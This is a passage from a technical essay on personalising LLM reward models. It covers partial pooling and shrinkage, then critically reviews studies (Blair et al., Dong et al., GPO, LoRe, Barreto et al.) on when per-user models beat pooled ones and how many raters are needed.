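This exceeds the error of individual estimates when b² is greater than t² + s²/n. With nine answers per person, as in the example, the group stops helping on average when b² exceeds 2, which means the two populations' means are more than 1.41 standard deviations apart. With one answer per person, the limit rises to 10, because a single answer is so noisy that even a badly chosen group can improve the estimate. With 81 answers, it falls to 1.11. Recruiting more raters from the first country does not reduce b, because it only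 gives a more precise estimate of the wrong population's mean.

The developer can reduce the damage by measuring how far the new users' averages lie from the imported mean. This spread reflects t² + b² plus noise, so the estimated weight on the users' own answers rises. In the example with b² at 2, the weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the average error would fall from 1 to 0.75. Partial pooling then helps again, although less than it would with the right group.

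In 1961, Charles Stein and Willard James showed that an estimator that sets its weight this way has a lower expected total squared error than separate averages when there are at least three quantities. This holds whatever the true values are and whatever point the estimator shrinks towards, but if that point is the group's own mean, as with the batters, there must be at least four quantities. The proof assumes that the noise is normal, independent and equally large for every quantity.

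The theorem guarantees only a lower expected total error. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, discusses a 1977 example from Efron and Morris that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. If a sample of cars is 40% foreign, shrinkage pulls that figure towards the overall mean of about 27%. If the researcher records domestic cars instead, shrinkage pulls 60% towards 27%. The first procedure lowers the estimated share of foreign cars and the second raises it, yet either one lowers the expected total error over the 19 quantities. The guarantee is therefore no evidence that batting averages are informative about cars, or that a pool of raters improves the estimate for a particular user.

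A group that resembles the person improves an estimate more than a general one does. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* uses kidney function, which declines with age, to show how to build such a group without splitting the data into small pieces. Researchers had tested 157 volunteers and needed a prediction for a possible donor aged 55. The only volunteer of that age had scored −0.01, while a line fitted to all 157 gave −1.46 at 55. Most statisticians would trust the line. Shrinkage can then pull each person's estimate towards the line's value for their age, instead of towards one mean for everybody as in the simpler method. A reward model could likewise start a new user from the typical preferences of people who share their language or profession, if those characteristics predict preferences.

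### From averages to preferences

Market researchers have applied partial pooling to preferences since the 1990s, in a method called hierarchical Bayes conjoint analysis. In conjoint analysis, buyers choose between products that differ in several features, such as laptops with different prices, weights and battery lives, and the researcher infers how much each feature matters to each buyer. The researcher usually models these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula or its extension to more than two options. Ten answers from one buyer can't determine fifteen feature weights, so a model fitted to that buyer alone would have no unique solution.

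The hierarchical model treats each buyer's feature weights as a draw from a population distribution, and estimates that distribution and every buyer's weights together. Estimates for buyers who answer many questions consistently stay close to their own data, while the rest move towards the population mean. The model also estimates which preferences tend to occur together. If people who want a light laptop usually want a long battery life too, a buyer's choices about laptop weight change the estimate for battery life, even if that buyer has answered no questions about batteries.

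An adaptive reward model with a few parameters per user has nearly the same structure, so the weight formula is a reasonable guide to it. Shrinkage worked for the batters even though hits, like choices between two answers, are not normally distributed. The reward model would need more than one weight, though, because people may differ a lot in how long they like answers to be and hardly at all in whether they want them to be accurate. A person's own data should therefore count for more on length than on accuracy.

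The formula fits much less well when a developer retrains a whole neural network for each user. Networks with very different weights can give identical scores, so averaging the weights of two users' networks need not produce a compromise between their preferences. The individual model's error also doesn't simply fall as s²/n, because a user's answers concern particular prompts, and ten comparisons of recipes may be little help in predicting what that user wants from legal advice. Developers who continue training a pooled model on one user's answers control the balance between group and individual preferences indirectly, through the number and size of the training steps. More training moves the model further from the pooled one, but too much makes it fit the noise in the user's answers.

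When the model has to choose between two answers, it also needs to rank them correctly rather than minimise squared error, and shrinkage can reduce the error while reversing the ranking. Suppose a user's true score for answer A is 0.5 higher than for B, the lead estimated from the user's own noisy data is 2.5, and the group prefers B by 3. With equal weights, the shrunken estimate puts B ahead by 0.25. Its error is 0.75, compared with 2 for the estimate from the user's own data, but it ranks the wrong answer first.

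## Respectful agents and driverless cars: two studies with opposite results

Shrinkage gives a person's own answers more weight when people differ more. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) compared individual and pooled models on two tasks that differed in how much people agreed. Individual models did better when people judged whether an agent was respectful. When people judged what a driverless car should do in a crash, the pooled model did about as well or clearly better, depending on how the researchers described the crash to it. The 2025 version of the paper, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, has the same accuracy figures.

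### The two tasks

In the orchard study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo labelled 50 short scenes according to whether a blue agent behaved respectfully. The agent moved around a six-by-six grid of apples and garbage with four orchards, one belonging to the blue agent and the others to three grey agents. In the car study, nine people from the same university labelled 50 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website where millions of visitors have decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Participants chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, and the consequences fall partly on people other than the user.

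Participants agreed less about respect (Fleiss' kappa of 0.336) than about the car (0.460). The preprint's discussion also gives 0.23 for the orchard study at one point, but the 2025 version gives 0.336 throughout. Both values are below the car study's.

Blair and colleagues also listed the features each participant mentioned when explaining their judgements, which came to 12 for respect. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Some thought it acceptable to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had done the same first. For each pair of participants, the researchers divided the number of features both used by the number at least one of them used. This overlap averaged 0.357 for respect and 0.464 for the car. In the car study, eight of the nine participants wanted to minimise deaths and eight considered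 whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Overlap doesn't guarantee agreement, because two people who both consider a victim's gender may want to save different victims.

The researchers then trained small neural networks on 30 labels from each person and tested them on the other 20. Each individual model had one person's 30 labels, while the pooled models had 630 in the orchard study and 270 in the car study. Because the orchard labels were very uneven, the researchers used balanced accuracy for that study, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful scenes. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

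| Task and input | Individual models | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| Respect, from positions on the grid | 59% (53–65%) | 48% (46–50%) |
| Car, from 26 hand-built numbers | 79% (74–84%) | 77% (75–78%) |
| Car, from images | 67% (61–73%) | 77% (70–83%) |

Blair and colleagues infer that individual models suit tasks on which people disagree and pooled models suit tasks on which they agree. They write in their 2025 discussion that pooled models outperformed individual ones in the car study, but this is true only for images. With hand-built numbers, the individual models were 2 percentage points ahead. This is best treated as a tie, because the intervals overlap and the lead amounts to about four of the 180 predictions (20 test answers for each of nine people).

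### Why images favoured pooling

The change from numbers to images is the best-controlled comparison in the two studies, because the people, dilemmas and labels stayed the same. Disagreement between people therefore can't explain why individual models went from 2 points ahead to 10 points behind.

The 26 numbers describe how the two outcomes of a dilemma differ. Twenty of them are differences in character counts, such as how many more girls or old men one outcome has than the other, and the rest cover things like the crossing signal. A network that receives these numbers only has to learn how much each one matters to the person, and 30 labels are enough for a rough estimate. If the network receives an image instead, it also has to learn what a girl or an old man looks like, using only the labels "stay" and "swerve".

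Recognising the characters is the same problem for every participant, so labels from other people help with it even if those people have different values. In the shrinkage formula, images add noise to one person's labels without changing how much people differ, so the best weight on that person's own data falls. An adaptive model that shared its image recognition across people would be a natural compromise, but Blair and colleagues did not test one. Reward models for chatbots probably fall between the two cases, because they start from an LLM that can already process text but may still have to learn from the labels which qualities of an answer people care about.

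Partial pooling, a compromise between shared and individual models, can help even with hand-built inputs. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, trained models on eight Moral Machine answers per person and tested them on the next five. Their best model, a hierarchical one like those in conjoint analysis, predicted choices better than both models that gave everyone the same values and models that learned about each person separately. The tie in the car study was between these two extremes, so partial pooling might have beaten both.

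More labels may not have improved the pooled model in the car study much, because 77% accuracy from only 270 labels looks close to the most a pooled model can reach. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) fitted pooled models to a far larger set of Moral Machine answers, and they reached about 76% whether they used 181 features or 1,562. The dilemmas and participants were different from those in the car study.

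### Why pooling failed on respect

Disagreement alone cannot explain the pooled model's 48% in the orchard study. If half the labels had been "respectful", a kappa of 0.336 would mean that two participants agreed 67% of the time, and a model that gave the majority's answer for every scene would match a participant's label at least that often. Uneven labels lower this figure, but a model that gave everyone the same answer could still reach a balanced accuracy of about 58% or more if it knew how the group had voted on each scene, at least 10 points above the actual pooled model. In the car study, assuming about as many votes to stay as to swerve, the same reasoning puts the best possible pooled model between 73% and 84%, and the actual one was within that range.

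One possible reason is that everyone labelled the same scenes. The 630 training labels covered at most 50 different scenes, and only 30 if the researchers set aside the same 20 for everybody. Pooling added conflicting opinions about these scenes but few or no new scenes. In related work on human evaluations of AI systems, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. In most preference datasets, different raters see different prompts, so adding raters also adds prompts.

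However, the car study had the same design and its pooled model did well. The orchard task was probably harder to learn from so few scenes. The network received the positions of agents, apples and garbage over time and had to infer whether the agent had picked up garbage before taking an apple, or had entered an orchard while its owner was away. Labelling a scene 21 times doesn't provide more examples of such sequences. According to the argument about images, pooling should help when inputs are hard, but it can do so only if the pooled data is varied enough.

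The scoring method may have further lowered the pooled model's results. Suppose most scenes look respectful to nearly everyone, and even the worst looks disrespectful to only 40% of participants. A pooled model that outputs the more likely label will label every scene respectful and get a balanced accuracy of 50%, even if its probabilities rank the scenes perfectly. A lower cut-off for "disrespectful" would recover some of the lost accuracy without any information about individuals.

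The orchard study still gives some evidence for personal differences. The individual models predicted better than the pooled model with one twenty-first as many labels, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. This is hard to explain unless participants applied different rules with some consistency. Blair and colleagues go further and attribute the low agreement to differences in values "rather than noise". They can't show how much of the disagreement was noise, because no participant judged the same scene twice.

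*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) did repeat its questions, which asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. It analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved many trade-offs, so no model could predict more than about 80% to 94% of these answers. If people are similarly inconsistent about crash dilemmas, the individual models' 79% accuracy may already be near the limit for the hardest dilemmas.

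The kidney study also avoids one weakness of the orchard study. Most of the kidney study's comparisons were randomly generated, so pooling added new situations. Individual models still had lower error rates than a pooled model, which supports using them when each person answers 180 questions or more. But the difference in error rates may not be due to pooling alone, because the pooled model was a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early LLM, trained on half of the data, while the individual models were small networks trained on 80% of each person's answers.

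### Learning from a conversation

Blair and colleagues built the neural networks mainly as a comparison for their own method, which learns a person's preferences through a conversation. In the orchard study, it works as follows:

1. The user names a value that the agent should follow, such as respect.
2. The system sorts more than a thousand scenes into clusters of similar ones and shows the user the most typical scene from each cluster. The user explains in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful.
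3. An LLM guesses which features the user relied on and suggests others, such as whether the agent helped to pick up garbage. The user replies to both, and may go back and explain the scenes again.
4. An LLM reads the conversation and estimates how likely the user is to call each of a new set of scenes respectful. The system shows the user the scene about which the LLM is least certain, and adds the user's explanation to the conversation.
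5. To judge any further scene, the LLM receives the whole conversation and a text version of the scene, and outputs "respectful" or "disrespectful".

The system measures uncertainty in step 4 as 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the two labels. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9. In principle, step 4 repeats until every scene's uncertainty falls below a chosen threshold, but the studies allowed only one round to save time. The method never changes the LLM's weights, so everything it has learned about the user is in the text of the conversation.

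This individual model reached a balanced accuracy of 68% on respect after the user had explained four scenes, compared with 59% and 48% for the trained networks. In the car study, it reached 65% after six explained dilemmas, below the pooled model's 77% and the individual networks' 79% with numbers and 67% with images. According to a figure caption in the preprint, the dialogue method consistently outperformed the other approaches in the car study, but these results contradict that.

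The conversations used fewer examples but took participants longer than labelling would have. They averaged 16 minutes in the orchard study and 18 in the car study. At the speed at which participants labelled, 30 labels would take about eight minutes in the orchard study and seven in the car study. In the orchard study, the longer conversation gave 9 points more accuracy than an individual network. In the car study, seven minutes of labelling would have produced a better model than 18 minutes of conversation. According to the 2025 version, the system ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current LLMs, so the same conversations would probably yield better predictions today.

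To see whether reflection helped, the researchers compared the full method with a simpler one that had the user's explanations but no discussion of features. The full method was 9 points better on respect (68% against 59%, 95% interval for the difference 5 to 13) and 12 points better on the car (65% against 53%, interval 4 to 27). According to the preprint, the simpler method used only what participants had written before the discussion, so it also lacked the explanation from step 4. But the 2025 version of the paper says the simpler method included examples chosen for uncertainty. If the preprint is right, some of the gain may have come from the extra example.

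A more serious problem with this comparison is that participants labelled the test scenes after the conversation. If the discussion changed what someone meant by respect, explanations given beforehand would be a poor guide to that person's labels, and the full method would have an advantage because it had recorded the change. The gain could come from better communication of an existing preference or from predicting a preference that the system had helped to create.

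### Preferences formed while answering

Some participants did report changing their minds. In interviews after the orchard study, several said they had begun with simple definitions of respect, such as staying in one's own orchard. Seven of the 21 expanded or refined their definition after seeing scenes that challenged it, and five said the system's suggestions had made them reconsider. In the car study, one participant began to consider new factors when the original ones were equal on both sides, another kept the same rules throughout, and a third relied on "vibes" for a few of the hardest dilemmas.

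If a person's definition changes after the first ten scenes, their early and late labels follow different rules, and a reward model trained on both will treat the change as noise. More data from the same session may not solve this. Discarding the early labels makes sense if the person has thought the matter through, but not if they have merely become tired. Keswani and colleagues found that about half of their participants based their choices on fewer features as the sessions went on. They point out that these participants may have settled on what mattered to them or may have been saving effort, and that choices alone can't show which.

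Sometimes people have no preference until they learn what the options are. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Every participant needed examples or a technical explanation for at least one feature. They could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. A system that required an immediate answer would have recorded guesses about these features. The researchers did not ask again later, so the study doesn't show whether these preferences lasted.

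Even a neutral conversation can have a temporary effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults wrote advice about real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. The others read fixed considerations written by AI. Those who had talked to an LLM then gave personal interests 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight, relative to social ones, than the others did, but the difference had largely disappeared by the next task.

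Participants in Blair and colleagues' studies labelled their test scenes immediately after talking to the system, when any such effect would be strongest. A personal model could therefore score well that day but predict the same person's labels less well a week later. Testing this would require a group that labels the scenes without any conversation, and a later session in which both groups relabel some of them.

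## Eight methods on three datasets: disagreement predicts the gain

The orchard and car studies were small. Dong and colleagues compared eight kinds of reward model on much larger datasets, with up to 100,000 training comparisons. Personalisation helped little on the dataset where people mostly agreed, but a lot on one built from opposite preferences.

### Three sources of disagreement

Only one of the datasets, Reddit TL;DR, contains human judgements. Raters read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. Dong and colleagues kept the five raters who made the most judgements.

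The preferences in P-SOUPS are artificial. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) wrote three pairs of opposite instructions: answer for an elementary school pupil or a PhD student, be concise or leave nothing out, and be friendly or unfriendly. An LLM wrote answers using these instructions, and GPT-4 judged which of two answers followed a given instruction better. Choosing one instruction from each pair gives eight types of user, but Dong and colleagues list six users in their statistics, presumably one for each instruction.

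Personal-LLM uses reward models in place of people. For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) collected eight answers from strong LLMs to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is one of these reward models or a weighted mixture of them. Dong and colleagues used eight simulated users. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that such users behave like real people. As a population, the simulated users matched US opinion surveys better than any LLM in an earlier study, but this is weak evidence that any one of them resembles a person.

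| Dataset | Users | Someone dissents | At least 30% dissent | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 instructions | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |

If all five TL;DR raters judged every comparison, these figures imply that any two of them agreed about 75% of the time, close to the 73% for InstructGPT's labellers. Whether TL;DR or Personal-LLM contains more disagreement depends on the measure. Comparisons with at least one dissenter are far more common in Personal-LLM, mostly because one user sides with the majority only 33% of the time. By contrast, comparisons with a large minority are more common in TL;DR.

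### Accuracy for known users

Two of the eight methods don't personalise: a ready-made reward model with no further training, and a pooled model. A third trains an individual model for each user. The other five give one model some information about the user:

- The simplest puts the user's ID in front of the prompt.
- Retrieval finds the user's three earlier comparisons with the most similar prompts and shows them to an LLM, which predicts the next choice.
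- The adaptive model of Li and colleagues learns a list of numbers for each user. It trains on everyone's choices twice over, once with the user's own numbers and once with those of a generic user.
- Variational preference learning infers a profile from a sample of the user's comparisons.
- Group Preference Optimization (GPO) also works from a sample, and its training consists of practice at adapting to different users.

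All the methods except the ready-made reward model build on LLaMA-2-7B, a small LLM from 2023. The table gives each method's accuracy with the largest training sets.

| Method | Reddit TL;DR | Personal-LLM | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 65% | 62% | 51% |
| Pooled model | 64% | 74% | 49% |
| Individual models | 62% | 86% | 80% |
| Adaptive model of Li and colleagues | 68% | 88% | 86% |
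| GPO | 59% | 81% | 51% |
| Variational preference learning | 64% | 74% | 62% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 61% | 72% | 50% |
| Retrieval | 49% | 51% | 48% |

On TL;DR, individual models did slightly worse than the pooled model, and the best personalised method beat the pooled model by 4 percentage points. The best gain was 14 points on Personal-LLM and 37 on P-SOUPS, where the pooled model performed at chance level because preferences were opposite. Dong and colleagues report a largest difference between methods of 36%, which is consistent with these rounded figures.

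Training one adaptive model on everybody's data beat training separate individual models by 6 points on TL;DR and P-SOUPS and by 2 on Personal-LLM. This advantage depended on having plenty of data. With only 1,000 training comparisons on P-SOUPS, the adaptive model reached 55% and the individual models 74%. With 10,000, the adaptive model led by 83% to 79%. A likely reason is that when users' tastes cancel out exactly, no kind of answer is better on average, so a shared model learns nothing useful until it learns which users prefer which qualities. That may also be why the model with the user's ID in the prompt never got past 51% on P-SOUPS, although the ID contained all the information it needed.

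Retrieval did no better than guessing, probably because the LLM was old and small. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) gave selected examples of a user's choices to Llama 3.3, a model ten times larger. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 62% for users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous LLMs.

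### Does disagreement explain the gain?

Dong and colleagues conclude that the gain from personalisation correlates strongly with the room for personalisation, the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and the user's consistency. Their own numbers don't fit this well. The simulated users in Personal-LLM are perfectly consistent and the pooled model's accuracy is 74%, so the room is 26 points. The room on TL;DR is also 26 points if human consistency is 90%, the highest figure they consider likely. Yet the best gain was 14 points on Personal-LLM and only 4 on TL;DR.

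The TL;DR figure is misleading because most of the pooled model's errors there had little to do with differences between raters. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would have matched these raters 81% to 87% of the time, or somewhat less if each rater's own vote were excluded from the majority. The pooled model matched them 64% of the time, no better than the ready-made model. It often failed to predict preferences that most of the raters shared, and a better pooled model could have fixed much of that.

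The share of comparisons with any dissent ranks the three datasets in the same order as the gain from personalisation, but there are only three, and they also differ in subject matter and in whether the users are human. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, ran a cleaner test by changing only how much simulated users differed. They created 1,000 users from Personal-LLM's reward models, with 45 comparisons each, and another 1,000 new users with nine each. LoRe, which fits a few weights per user, beat the pooled model by 7.4 points when users differed most, with nearly every user following a single reward model rather than a mix. It won by 6.6 points with moderate diversity and by 2.8 when users were most alike.

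So the gain from personalisation grows with disagreement if the method can exploit it. Variational preference learning and another personalised method in the same test stayed within 1.5 points of the pooled model at every level of diversity. The pooled model was 86% to 93% accurate, much better than in Dong and colleagues' study, probably because each comparison in this test paired a user's highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

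### Which users gained

Dong and colleagues also report the accuracy for each Personal-LLM user from one run, in which the individual models averaged 81% and the pooled model averaged 72%. User 8 is the one who usually disagrees with the majority.

| Method | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | User 6 | User 7 | User 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 83% | 82% | 82% | 78% | 86% | 73% | 58% | 35% |
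| Individual models | 87% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 89% | 89% | 73% | 71% |
| Adaptive model of Li and colleagues | 90% | 83% | 85% | 88% | 86% | 95% | 88% | 57% |
| GPO | 83% | 46% | 76% | 79% | 80% | 84% | 49% | 81% |

Three users accounted for nearly all of the average gain from individual models. User 8 gained 36 points, and users 6 and 7 gained 16 and 15. The other five gained less than half a point on average, and two of them lost accuracy. The pooled model was right only 35% of the time for user 8, which is worse than chance.

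The adaptive model did better than individual models for six of the eight users but 14 points worse for user 8. This pattern is expected from shrinkage, which helps most people but harms those furthest from the group average. GPO was the best method for user 8 but fell below chance for users 2 and 7, so its average hides large differences between users.

### New users with 30 to 300 comparisons

GPO was designed for people who have given few answers. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, add a small network to an existing LLM and train it as follows:

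1. The LLM turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that summarises the text.
2. The training procedure picks a group, which can be a single person, and splits its known preferences at random into examples and test questions.
3. The small network receives the examples with their preference scores and predicts the scores for the test questions.
4. The procedure adjusts the network to reduce its errors, then repeats the exercise with other groups and different numbers of examples.

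The network adapts to a new user by taking that user's comparisons as examples, without changing its weights. Zhao and colleagues first tested GPO on predicting how a group's answers to opinion survey questions would divide among the options. It beat the best alternative by 7.1% for 22 US demographic groups and by 8.4% for 14 countries.

Dong and colleagues compared GPO with two simpler ways of serving new users, on Personal-LLM only. One was a plain warm start with a single pass through the new user's comparisons. The other used the individual model of the most similar existing user.

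| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, unchanged | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Pooled model, then trained on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Model of the most similar user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Individual models trained on the full dataset reached 85%, so GPO needed only 100 comparisons to match them.

The plain warm start made the pooled model worse at every data size. Noisy answers can't be the cause, because these simulated users never contradict themselves. A more plausible explanation is that a seven-billion-parameter network can fit 30 comparisons in many ways, and pooled training gives it no information about which ways match real differences between users. GPO gets that information by practising on one user after another. But Dong and colleagues report only one recipe for the warm start, and smaller or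 more numerous training steps might have worked better. Their result gives reason to doubt that starting from a pooled model is enough by itself, but not that a warm start can work when the starting model has been trained for adaptation.

Borrowing the most similar user's model barely changed the accuracy. With only a handful of existing users, the closest match may be a poor one. A larger pool doesn't necessarily fix this. Zollo and colleagues searched 10,000 simulated users for the 20 most similar to each new user, then showed an LLM three answers that those users had liked. The LLM's answers suited the new user only slightly better than when it was shown examples from that user's unrelated history.

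GPO's success may be largely due to how Personal-LLM creates its users. If new users are mixtures of the same few reward models as existing users, 30 consistent choices may be enough to work out the mixture. Real people can have preferences unlike those of any earlier user. GPO was also at chance on P-SOUPS and 5 points behind the pooled model on TL;DR, even for users it had trained on.

### The personalisation tax

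Fitting a reward model to a user's preferences can damage its existing abilities. Dong and colleagues call this the personalisation tax. They fitted the ready-made reward model to each dataset, then tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better answer on safety, reasoning and ordinary chat.

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fitting | 92% | 84% | 96% |
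| TL;DR, individual | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| Personal-LLM, individual | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| P-SOUPS, individual | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% |

In these results, individual models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. Dong and colleagues say that personalisation can reduce performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%, but the 20-point loss was on chat. The pooled model lost more than the individual models in every comparison. After training on P-SOUPS, it lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning.

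The tax therefore seems to come from further training on narrow preferences, whether or not the model personalises. The P-SOUPS labels favour answers that are simple, brief or unfriendly, and do not train the model to keep preferring correct or harmless ones. Pooling may increase the tax because contradictory labels keep changing the model without teaching it anything. A developer could limit the damage by using a separate, shared model to filter out unsafe answers and personal scores only to rank the rest. Cai and colleagues suggest such a combination but did not test it.

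Personalisation can also have drawbacks that RewardBench would not measure. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLMs that were given a user's profile or material from earlier conversations, without retraining. Every model left more of the useful options out of its answers when it had this information.

### Results with more real users

Later tests on real people found much smaller gains than Dong and colleagues found with simulated users. Cai and colleagues used 40 TL;DR raters instead of five, and treated half of them as new users with 50 comparisons each. GPO, which had beaten the pooled model by 9 to 11 points on Personal-LLM, predicted the new users' choices 68.0% to 68.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% to 68.2% for the pooled model. For new users in PRISM, the dataset of conversations from 75 countries, both scored 64.2%. With the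 same underlying reward model, Cai and colleagues' own method, which trains the starting weights for adaptation, beat the pooled model by 0.7 to 1.3 points for new users.

Bose and colleagues reported larger gains on the same two datasets. LoRe scored 71.0% on PRISM against 62.5% for their pooled model, and beat it by 3 to 6 points on TL;DR. When Cai and colleagues reran LoRe, it scored 63.0% on PRISM, below their pooled model, and beat that model by half a point on TL;DR. The two groups must have prepared the data or the models differently, since the ready-made reward model scored 57% on TL;DR in one study and 63% in the other. Part of LoRe's original lead may have come from a weak pooled model.

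Ryan and colleagues used data from 131 Chatbot Arena users and about 720 PRISM users. To favour personalisation, they kept only comparisons on which LLM judges disagreed and requests that seemed likely to divide people. The pooled model was right 68% to 71% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 62% to 64% on PRISM, depending on the size of the underlying LLM. GPO was right 54% to 58% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 55% to 56% on PRISM. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the pooled model also trained on the data that the filter removed. But a developer would have the same advantage, since a pooled model can use comparisons from people who answered only once.

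The typical user in Ryan and colleagues' study supplied 7 comparisons on Chatbot Arena and 22 on PRISM. Dong and colleagues' five TL;DR raters supplied far more. With 1,000 training comparisons, the best adaptive model was 2 points behind the pooled one, but it was 6 points ahead with 10,000 and 4 points ahead with 35,000. Those five were the busiest raters on a single task, so they may not represent other people. Still, their results suggest that real raters have some stable differences in taste and that a model needs many answers to find them.

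## Reward features: why the pooled data must record who answered

When raters differ in taste, a model may need many answers to learn how, but a typical pooled dataset doesn't show which answers came from the same person. Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that developers should attach an anonymous rater ID to every answer. They work out how much knowing the user helps and how many raters a developer needs. They then propose a model that uses the IDs to learn how people differ and adapts to a new user from a few dozen comparisons.

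### Choosing before or after learning who the user is

Barreto and colleagues present the problem as a game. A player picks answer A or B to a prompt, the game draws a user at random, and the player wins if that user prefers the answer picked. In another version, the player learns who the user is before picking.

Suppose 60% of users prefer A nine times in ten, and the other 40% prefer B nine times in ten. A player who has to pick before seeing the user does best by always picking A, and wins 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58). A player who knows the user can pick each user's usual favourite, and wins 90% of the time.

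In general, let z be the probability that a particular user prefers A. The best possible success rates are:

without knowing the user: max(average of z, 1 − average of z)

knowing the user: average of max(z, 1 − z)

Knowing the user never lowers the success rate, but raises it only if some users usually prefer the less popular answer. If 60% of users prefer A nine times in ten and the other 40% prefer A six times in ten, the player should pick A for everybody and wins 78% of the time, with or without knowing the user. The two groups differ in how often they prefer A, but that doesn't change which answer to give them.

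Anonymous data can't show which case applies. In the original example, 58% of choices favour A. If nobody would have preferred to declare a tie, a theorem by Saravanan and colleagues implies that this figure is consistent with any lasting disagreement τ from 0 to 0.97. At 0, every user picks A 58% of the time, so knowing the user gives a player no advantage. At 0.97, 58% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, so a player who knows the user wins every round. The true value is 0.61. Linking each person's answers would reveal this disagreement, because the same person asked twice would pick A both times in 49% of cases, while two people chosen at random would both pick A in 34%.

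### More raters or more answers from each

A developer wants a model that predicts well for the whole population, but can only measure its loss on the raters' answers. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between the loss measured on the raters' answers and the loss across the population. If m raters give n answers each, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

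The formula uses the training loss, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. W is the variance of this loss across a single rater's answers, averaged over raters. It is high if raters often make mistakes or if some comparisons are much harder to predict than others. B is the variance in average loss from one rater to another, which is high if the model predicts some people well and others badly. g depends only on how certain the developer wants to be, and is about 3.7 for 95% certainty.

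With many raters, the limit is close to √(2g(W/(mn) + B/m)). The W term shrinks as the total number of answers, mn, grows, while the B term shrinks only as the number of raters, m, grows. More answers from the same people therefore reduce the noise within raters, but not the risk that these people are unlike the rest of the population.

The table shows the limit for W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and 95% certainty. The first three rows all use 10,000 answers.

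| Raters | Answers from each | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |

For a fixed number of answers, the limit is lowest when each answer comes from a different rater. A hundred raters who each answered unlimited questions would provide little more information than a hundred who each answered 100.

This formula applies to a model that the developer chose before seeing the answers. Training selects a model because it fits the answers, so its loss on them is misleadingly low. Barreto and colleagues derive another limit that accounts for this by replacing g with ln(2N/δ), where N is roughly the number of meaningfully different models that training could have produced. The limit depends only on the logarithm of N, so a developer can often use a much more flexible model without changing the limit much.

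A user-aware model can match any pooled model by making the same predictions for every user, so its N is larger. If everybody has the same preferences, the best user-aware model is the pooled one, so the extra flexibility brings no benefit and generally increases the amount of data needed.

If people disagree, a user-aware model can reduce both the loss and the variation between raters. In the game, a pooled model that gives A a 58% chance has an average loss, before rescaling, of 0.58 for people who usually prefer A and 0.84 for people who usually prefer B. A model that uses each person's own probabilities has an average loss of 0.33 for everyone, so the variation between raters falls to zero. The user-aware model may still need more data because its N is larger. If its predictions for each user could be completely unrelated to those for other users, the logarithm of N could grow in proportion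 to the number of users, which might cancel the benefit of recruiting more raters. This is a reason to share most of the model between users.

### How many answers a rater must give

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) write in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that there is "no hope to cluster users" when users are unlabelled and may give only one comparison each. Adding rater IDs wouldn't help if each rater gave only one answer, because no two answers would share an ID.

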